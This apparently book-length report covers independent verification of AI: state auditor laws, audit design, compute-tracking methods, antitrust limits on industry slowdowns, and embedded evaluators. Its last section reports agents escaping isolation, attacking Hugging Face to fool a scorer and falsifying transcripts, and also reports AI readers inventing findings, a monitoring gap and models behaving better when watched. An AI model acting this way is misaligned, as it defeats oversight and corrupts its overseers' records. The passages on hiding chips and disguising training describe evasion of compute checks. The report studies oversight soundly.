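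The second row assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only a share *r*, the weak regulator earns 100 × (1 − 0.8r) on average, which is less than 70 only if *r* is above 37.5 percent. So even the better incentive fails unless the government can catch more than that share of the verifiers' mistakes.

### From private regulators to verifiers

Independent verification organizations (IVOs) have a narrower job than Clark and Hadfield's private regulators, because they check AI systems against rules that others write. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that lawmakers decide which risks need checking and that a separate body set the standards.

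Fathom, an American non-profit, has promoted IVOs, and *SB 813* (2026), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, lists it as the source of the state's bill. The idea became much narrower on its way to becoming law, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. An early draft would have required the attorney general to license private organizations, for three years at a time, which would certify AI models and could withdraw certification.

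In return, a developer with a certified model would have had a defense against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut. They then dropped the presumption. Under the final law, an audit done to an identified standard is relevant in court but doesn't settle the case.

The legal protection would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer. But it would have made an injured person's chances in court depend on a private certifier, possibly one the developer had chosen. Dropping it was probably right, though it left California with a voluntary system that companies have less reason to join.

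### Voluntary in California, mandatory in Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how organizations apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs), what qualifies them and when they lose the status. The law does not require any AI company to hire an IVO. An IVO can charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

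AB 1405 regulates auditors whether or not they are IVOs. From January 1, 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling or conducting audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors cannot assess their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must also report what they could not check, including any gaps in their access.

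An earlier draft of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

Illinois requires some AI developers to be audited but does not license the auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each covered developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

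The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and following it. But the developer writes the plan and chooses the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, so a company could pass the audit by following a weak plan.

The auditor can see whatever materials the audit reasonably requires, but the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency are also entitled only to a redacted report, so officials may not see everything the auditor found.

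| Measure | Status | Must AI companies submit to checks? | Who approves the checkers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law; state must set the rules by January 2028 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Law; takes full effect in January 2029 | No, but auditors must register | The same agency keeps the register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot program | No | Consumer protection department, for up to five IVOs |
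| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in January 2028 | Yes, every year | No one; the developer picks a competent auditor |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Yes, every six months | US Commerce Department |

Only the last of these combines licensing verifiers with a requirement to use them, as Clark and Hadfield proposed. A separate federal discussion draft from June 2026 would do the same. It would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits, except in cases of willful misconduct. That protection might draw more firms into the business, but a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its license.

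Illinois bans paying auditors according to their findings, and it bans financial interests between auditor and developer. But auditors may still be tempted to be lenient, mainly because they want next year's contract, as Gujarat's auditors did before the experiment there. Developers face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

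Governing (2026) reports that the bill passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, with support from AI companies. Companies could support even a strong law, since a careful developer gains when its rivals have to meet the same standard. But they would have been less willing to support a law that let the state choose the auditors.

A yearly audit is also unlikely to catch an emergency as it develops. Illinois instead relies on developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

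### How much can an auditor establish?

An audit can range from reading a company's documents to searching its computers for evidence that the documents are false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know which kind they are getting. At the lowest level, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The second level requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company. At the fourth and highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

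The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It says the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. This limits the use of audits in emergencies, because an official who suspects a developer of hiding something needs an audit at one of those top levels.

The more assurance auditors were expected to give, the more access they would get. That access could include the model's internal workings, details of how the company trained it and allocates computing power, records of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Findings would lapse when their stated conditions no longer held, because a change to a model can make a report misleading within days.

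Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and industry, to protect their independence. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), could revoke accreditation. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise the auditors of listed companies.

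On payment, the paper's summary of recommendations says only that alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors "should also be urgently explored". Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that already evaluate AI models or might sell such audits, so they have a stake in the market it calls for, but they also know better than most people what companies refuse to show.

### Paying verifiers from a common fund

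Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring AI companies to pay into a common fund in advance, with fees that reflect how much work their systems would take to check. One body would license the IVOs. A fund administrator, housed within that body but governed separately, would collect the fees and hire the IVOs. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and outside accountants would audit the fund every year.

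An evaluation would then go as follows:

1. Licensed IVOs bid by submitting a plan that says what they would test, how, and what information they would need.
2. A committee rejects plans that are technically inadequate or insecure, and compares prices only among the rest. If several IVOs qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
3. The company can object if it documents a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it cannot choose a different IVO.
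4. The administrator pays as the IVO completes agreed stages of the work. An IVO earns nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures.

If the company will not share information the IVO needs, an arbitrator settles the dispute. An IVO that still lacks evidence can report that as its finding, so a company cannot pass by withholding information.

The fund would have separate accounts for ordinary evaluations, research and training, public reporting, and administration. A fifth account would hold a reserve for repeating evaluations and responding to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. The reserve is the part of the plan that would help most in an emergency, because an official could use it and a list of licensed firms to send in a second team without first finding money or asking the developer's permission. The bidding and arbitration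 would be too slow in an emergency, so the reserve would need its own rules for choosing a team quickly.

Kalkar and colleagues model the compulsory fee on the one that listed companies must by law pay to the PCAOB. They contrast the PCAOB with the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board and cannot take it back, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

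The plan goes well beyond the enacted laws, since California lets the assessed company pay its assessor and Illinois lets the company choose its assessor. It also needs several institutions that, as the paper acknowledges, do not exist yet.

The two design papers disagree about what to check. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company, because harm can come from a model it never releases. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to one version of a system in one use, because a model that is harmless for drafting emails may be unfair when it screens job applicants. They worry that the field will become good at answering developers' questions and neglect the schools and employers that use the products. Some of them run evaluation organizations, which would gain from a market that included those users. The company-wide approach is more useful for emergencies, since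 a model might escape control before anyone outside the company has used it.

### The dispute over private oversight

Supporters of private verifiers point to the government's shortage of skilled people. A private firm can pay market salaries, and several firms can try different methods at once. Brundage and colleagues add that companies in other industries routinely show confidential information to financial auditors and testing laboratories, so AI companies could too.

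Critics expect AI companies to seek out the most lenient verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top grade for its mortgage securities from one rating agency could pay another. Supporters can reply that this is an argument against letting companies choose their verifier, and that a common fund removes that choice. This is a good reply, but no state has adopted such a fund for AI.

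Supporters also point out that the government can revoke a bad verifier's license. That threat is weaker when there are few verifiers. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four big firms were left to audit most large companies. In 2005 American prosecutors chose not to put one of them, KPMG, on trial over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three. A government with two competent AI verifiers would face the same problem if it had to consider revoking one's license during an emergency.

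Capture can also happen without money. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom Kalkar and colleagues cite, found that evaluators and AI company staff often belong to the same social circles and share ideas about which risks matter. Disclosing shareholdings would not reveal these influences. Moving the work into a public agency would not remove them, because government testers mostly come from the same small group of people.

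Others want the experts to work for the public. Drug regulation shows how this could be done without a large cost to taxpayers. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, but the agency's own staff review the evidence and decide whether to approve the drug. Kalkar and colleagues use this as a precedent for making AI companies pay, but it equally supports using the money to hire public testers.

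Supporters of private verifiers answer that government salary limits would still drive away the best candidates, and that politicians can pressure public employees, as critics fear is happening at the federal testing center. These are real problems, but private verifiers would still face some political pressure from the officials who grant and revoke their licenses.

Some people would combine the two. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated IVOs working alongside other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. A stronger reason to combine them is that a government with no ability to test AI systems cannot tell a good verifier from a bad one, so it needs some testers of its own even if private firms do most of the work. This would cost less than a full public inspectorate, but more than the United States spends now.

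### What American law lets a private body decide

The US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can hand to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help set hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law under which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission decided. Since then, courts have mainly asked whether the private body is subordinate to a public one.

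The Court applied this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Telecommunications companies must pay into a federal fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private non-profit estimates each quarter how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the figures to set the rate companies pay. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the proposed rate takes effect. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its taxing power, partly to the non-profit.

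The Court upheld the program by six votes to three. It reasoned that the non-profit only makes recommendations and that the FCC, which appoints its board and approves its budget, makes the decisions. The ruling is encouraging for a common fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose, as long as a public body sets the fees.

Courts have been more suspicious when a private body can punish someone on its own. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

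FINRA tried to expel a member firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure, and Alpine sued. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a later review might come after the firm had closed. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's other powers in place. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

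Most of the current AI proposals look safe by these standards. Kalkar and colleagues would use an IVO's findings as evidence and leave any penalty to regulators or courts. In Illinois, the auditor writes a report and only the attorney general can enforce the law. The limits on Congress also do not apply directly to state legislatures, which have their own constitutional rules on delegation. A federal version of Clark and Hadfield's original plan would be more vulnerable because private regulators would write binding rules. The government could reduce that risk by approving the rules first.

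The hardest case is a verifier with the power to stop a dangerous model. If its finding alone could keep a model off the market, the company could argue that it was in the same position as Alpine. A short halt while an official reviewed the finding would be easier to defend, but the official would have to understand the evidence and decide within days. No court has ruled on such a law for AI.

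## 2024–2026: Proposals for private checks on AI computing

A licensed verifier can test only the models that a developer shows it, and anyone who wanted to break a limit on AI would train a model in secret. Detecting secret training requires knowing where the advanced chips are and what they are being used for. Private firms hold most of this information. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and cloud providers know who rents their chips.

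### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow down together. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

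They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they disagreed about whether one would help. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the tools before the government got involved. In its statement, OpenAI spoke of contributing to government-led work (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

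### How much can hidden chips do?

Most proposals would limit the computing that goes into training a model, because it is easier to measure than the model's abilities. Suppose governments ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Illinois's audit law. A country has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40 percent of that in practice. In 30 days they perform

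100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations

Now suppose inspectors watch 90,000 of the chips and miss the other 10,000. To reach the limit, the hidden chips need

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

If checks miss a tenth of the chips, there are therefore still more than nine months in which an informant or an unusual electricity bill might reveal the secret. But the delay depends on the number of hidden chips, so in a country with a million chips, a hidden tenth would finish in 30 days.

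The hidden chips don't have to be in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together. Two such sites would be enough in this example, so inspectors can't watch only the biggest data centers. Better training methods would also help a cheater. If a new technique halved the computing needed for a given ability, the hidden chips would reach that ability in about 145 days and would stay below the limit.

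### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart, who wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips. Those companies know how many chips they have made and who bought them. Inspectors would start from those records or from each country's own declaration, count the chips in the data centers, and install cameras to show whether any were removed.

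An outside firm could count the chips, much as Cotecna checked goods entering Iraq. Like Cotecna, it would see only what passed through the declared sites. Only a state can admit foreign inspectors to data centers on its territory, or punish a company that falsifies its sales records. If states agreed to this, inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the report. Chips that companies sold before the count began would be harder to trace.

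### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip could also prove roughly where it is. Servers in known places send it messages, and it signs each reply with a secret key stored inside it. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers can narrow down its location. The chip's owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

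The weak point is the chip's key, because someone who extracts it can answer location checks from a permitted country while the chip runs in a forbidden one. MIRI says current chips were not built to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

American lawmakers want location checks for a narrower purpose, to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0. Accounts of that version conflict. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that it did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown and accepted some of their existing security practices. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relying on a press release from a House select committee, says it did require location verification.

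By November the Senate had put the measure in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cited unnamed people who said congressional leaders had agreed to keep it in the final bill. The measure would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. That leaves a lot for the department to decide, because inventory monitoring could be much weaker than verifying every chip's location. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, so location checks were not yet legally required.

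Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, acted without waiting for the law. In the week that congressional leaders settled on the bill, it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track chips' locations for US government audits, though a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing. An industry group that Nvidia belonged to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The announcement undercuts the claim that tracking ordinary customers' chips is infeasible, although Nvidia had an obvious reason to look cooperative that week, since senators were questioning its chief executive about export controls.

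### Telling training from ordinary use

Developers can train a model and answer customers' questions on the same chips. Enforcing a treaty that limited training but not use would require a way to tell the two apart. A cloud provider can see some signs of which is happening, such as how much electricity the chips draw and how much data passes between them, without reading its customers' data. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does.

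A government that wanted to cheat could disguise these signs, for example by running pointless calculations to change the power draw. Scher and Thiergart think this would make the work difficult to classify, though it would be easier if checkers could first study samples of the code. They are more hopeful about making large training runs impractical by letting chips exchange data freely within a group of, say, 128, but severely limiting the data that could enter or leave the group.

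To see how this works, suppose the limit is 1 megabyte a second, which is plenty for text. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored in two bytes each, has to send about 2 terabytes to share one full update:

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

Training normally takes many thousands of updates. Developers can compress the data and exchange it less often, so the limit would need a wide margin. Reinforcement learning is also a problem for any such check, because the model learns from scores on its own answers, and generating those answers looks much like ordinary use.

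The UN board describes a simpler role for cloud providers. A developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model, and the provider would confirm that it had done so before renting out the computing power. Banks already check customers' identities, and airlines check passenger lists, under similar legal duties. Only states can impose such a duty, and unless most of them do, a developer can rent chips in a country that doesn't. The check would also miss developers that own their data centers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule as a first step toward cutting off Chinese firms' access to chip clusters that can train advanced models.

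### Re-running part of the work

Stronger evidence could come from a log of every job that a data center's chips have run. An outside checker would repeat some of the jobs on other machines and compare the results, allowing for tiny differences because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. The checker would then calculate whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a secret training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on the chips in the earlier example. The 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year, so the checker would have to account for about 92 percent of them to rule out a secret run of that size.

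The checker would not need to repeat anything like 92 percent of the work. Suppose the jobs are all the same size and 8 percent of the entries are false. The chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one false entry is

1 − 0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 98%

This is about the same whether the log contains ten thousand jobs or ten million. But it holds only if re-running a job exposes a false entry, and it doesn't cover chips missing from the log, so someone still has to count the chips first.

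Re-running a job also requires the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a way to protect them:

1. As the chips work, hardware that both sides trust records a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint that identifies the code and data without revealing them.
2. The developer later brings the code and data to a secure data center that both sides oversee.
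3. Computers there compare them with the fingerprint, so the developer can't substitute something innocent.
4. The computers run the checker's test and release only the result.

This also protects the checker's secrets. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a developer who saw the questions beforehand could train a model to pass.

Private firms are already building some of the equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot system for re-running work on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site run by Lucid Computing, a startup, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, which is a good safeguard against firms exaggerating what their products can do. Engineers could also build the shared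 data center, but only the rival governments could agree on where to put it, guard it together and accept its findings.

### What would work today

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that governments could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. The researchers rate agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies through computing infrastructure as not verifiable today and only "maybe" verifiable after five years. They deliberately assume that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss, that training methods improve quickly, and that militaries use AI for secret work. Because these assumptions make verification harder, the conclusion that most data-center rules could become verifiable is more convincing.

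Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because they think on-site inspectors can often make up for missing technology. Their estimates for checks between governments vary a lot by method.

| Check | How soon it could start |
|---|---|
| Counting chips in data centers | Almost immediately, if governments admit inspectors |
| Limiting data flow between groups of chips | Soon, with minor changes to existing technology and access to the site |
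| Adding a secure monitoring device to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version, then time to install it |
| Re-running work in a facility that rivals trust | Probably years, because the facility does not exist |

These studies are not independent of each other. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and he and Harack took part in the expert discussion behind the UN board's brief. The board heard a wider range of opinion. On using special hardware for useful checks between states, experts' estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to completely impossible.

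A company could let an outsider check its computing before any treaty exists. This is easier than checking a rival state, because a company is less likely to break the law and has fewer resources to defeat the security on its chips. Harack cites a demonstration by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined, who inspected the code together and then ran it on private data without revealing the data to one another. Such methods can use confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data hidden during processing. Harack thinks the approach could work at scale now. A developer could therefore hire a checker to confirm how much computing it used, without any new law, but this would reveal nothing about developers that refused.

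### Why others might not believe the results

Nvidia and the cloud providers earn more when customers use more computing, so they have a conflict of interest in enforcing a limit on it. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign against the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy advanced chips before Chinese ones. A supplier's reports would be more believable if the law required them, outsiders audited them and employees had a reason to expose false ones. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House.

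Foreign governments may distrust even honest American firms. China has little reason to accept location reports from software that an American company provides for US government audits, and American officials would probably be just as wary of reports from a Chinese cloud provider. The UN board suggests having experts from several countries check the hardware and software for backdoors. Jointly built data centers would give both sides the same evidence, as the 1986 seismic stations did, but the host government could still shut the centers down.

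Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough to protect commercial models, but is not confident it would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. A military that runs secret work on the same chips would have good reason to refuse checks until stronger protection exists.

### When competitors agree to slow down

AI companies that agree among themselves to limit computing may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically treat some agreements between competitors as illegal, such as those that simply fix prices or restrict output. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output. Companies would face much less legal risk if they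 funded safety research together while each decided its own timetable.

A good motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe construction, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay that proposed coordination among AI companies in democratic countries, possibly including limits on training compute. He acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations within hours. By September 21, the four companies faced a lawsuit claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow development, which could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic,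 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The claim may be hard to prove, because executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily agreed to act on it. Still, the suit gives company lawyers reason to worry about even discussing a limit.

Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that big companies would use it to keep competitors out. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have raised the same concern. The concern is reasonable because a limit on training could stop newer companies from catching up with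 the ones that negotiated it.

Officials were more open to issuing guidance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the Justice Department was considering it and that the head of its antitrust division had offered to meet any AI developer with a concern. A possible model is a 2014 statement by the two antitrust agencies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Similar guidance for AI could reassure companies that want to warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but it might not cover an agreement about how fast to develop models.

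Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, and many of them wanted guidance instead. Several suggested business review letters, the kind of assurance the Justice Department gave medical distributors in 2020, though others could still sue despite such a letter. If officials could justify a government-supervised agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, it would give the companies a defense in court.

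Congress could avoid much of the problem by setting the same limit for every developer, since the companies would then not need to agree on one themselves. An outside verifier could tell the government whether each developer had complied without revealing its plans to rivals. The law would not bind developers beyond the reach of American courts, and limiting them would require their own governments' consent.

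## July–December 2026: Outside evaluators at AI companies

Checks on chips can show how much computing an AI company uses, but not whether its AI systems are slipping out of its control. OpenAI had such an emergency in July 2026, while testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

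The National Transportation Safety Board investigates airliner crashes whether or not the manufacturer agrees. No American agency does the same for AI accidents, so without outside evaluators the public would have had to rely largely on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts. OpenAI invited two non-profits, METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control.

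### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents hid what they were doing. They planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back for two more days on August 5 and again on August 15, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

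The return visits greatly improved the investigation. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300, most of which came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To test whether this set was complete, they took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. A company can mislead investigators by choosing which genuine documents they see, and this check made that much less likely.

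The investigation also corrected the early explanation that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it.

Three people could not have read the transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens, the units in which AI models process text, each about three-quarters of a word. If the average was 3 million, the total was

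1,300 × 3 million = 3.9 billion tokens

Reading the material at 250 words a minute would take one person nearly a century of full-time work, so the researchers had AI agents do most of it. OpenAI eventually let the team run up to 400 million tokens a minute through its models, enough to process it all in about ten minutes. The agents used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, and METR took no other payment.

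The AI readers were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when it drafted a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the researchers asked a fourth to review the case, it suggested the description might be too harsh, because the other agents had approved the act. The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 percent of the attacking agents, and the researchers could not rule out that the readers had lied to them. The attacking agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. Every falsification the researchers found was an obvious small test, but more careful tampering would have been harder to spot.

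OpenAI had shut down the unreleased model behind most of the attack, so the team could not question it. The agreed questions also left out the company's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The report therefore contains a lot about what the agents did in one week and why, but very little about whether OpenAI should have prevented it, which is probably where a regulator would have started.

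OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the investigation's general scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

METR says in a footnote that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its researchers knew they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This is more worrying than the redactions themselves. Unlike Gujarat's pollution auditors, METR had no fee to lose, but it could lose access. It deserves credit for disclosing that this influenced its work.

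### Why evaluators want to work inside

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model remotely, shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, argues that such tests miss dangers that depend on how a company uses its models internally. It recommends embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get the kind of access employees have to systems, staff and documents, usually at the company's offices.

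METR carried out the first such evaluation in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how Anthropic monitors its own agents. Part of the monitoring covered only activity labeled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting could hide an agent's work from it. Testing only the model could not have revealed this weakness, which was in the systems around it.

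Evaluators working inside a company can also watch a model change during training. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent. A model can later stop mentioning this but still think it, so a test of the finished version may find nothing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, therefore argues that outsiders should examine whole training runs, a service it intends to offer.

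### The September promises

In his September 12 essay calling for slower AI development, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes Amodei's terms. Evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" too.

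On September 18 more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

- Evaluators have no other significant business with the company, no payment that depends on their findings, and full editorial control.
- Each company hosts several organizations with different expertise, and they can say where they disagree.
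- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to limited redaction, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- The company cannot retaliate against evaluators over an unflattering result, and their funding does not depend on pleasing it.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

Some of the signers run organizations that would do this work, so they had a stake in demanding access and secure funding. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had no obvious stake. The first condition would also cost evaluators money, because it would stop them from selling other services to the companies they assess.

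Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he fears that auditors who go for drinks with the staff every Friday will find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

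In August the non-profit lab Transluce reported that models gave slightly more cautious answers when they identified the user as an AI company employee. Newer models no longer mentioned in their reasoning that they had identified the user. An evaluator who works from a company's offices with a company account might therefore see better behavior than the public does.

### Duration, disclosure and escalation

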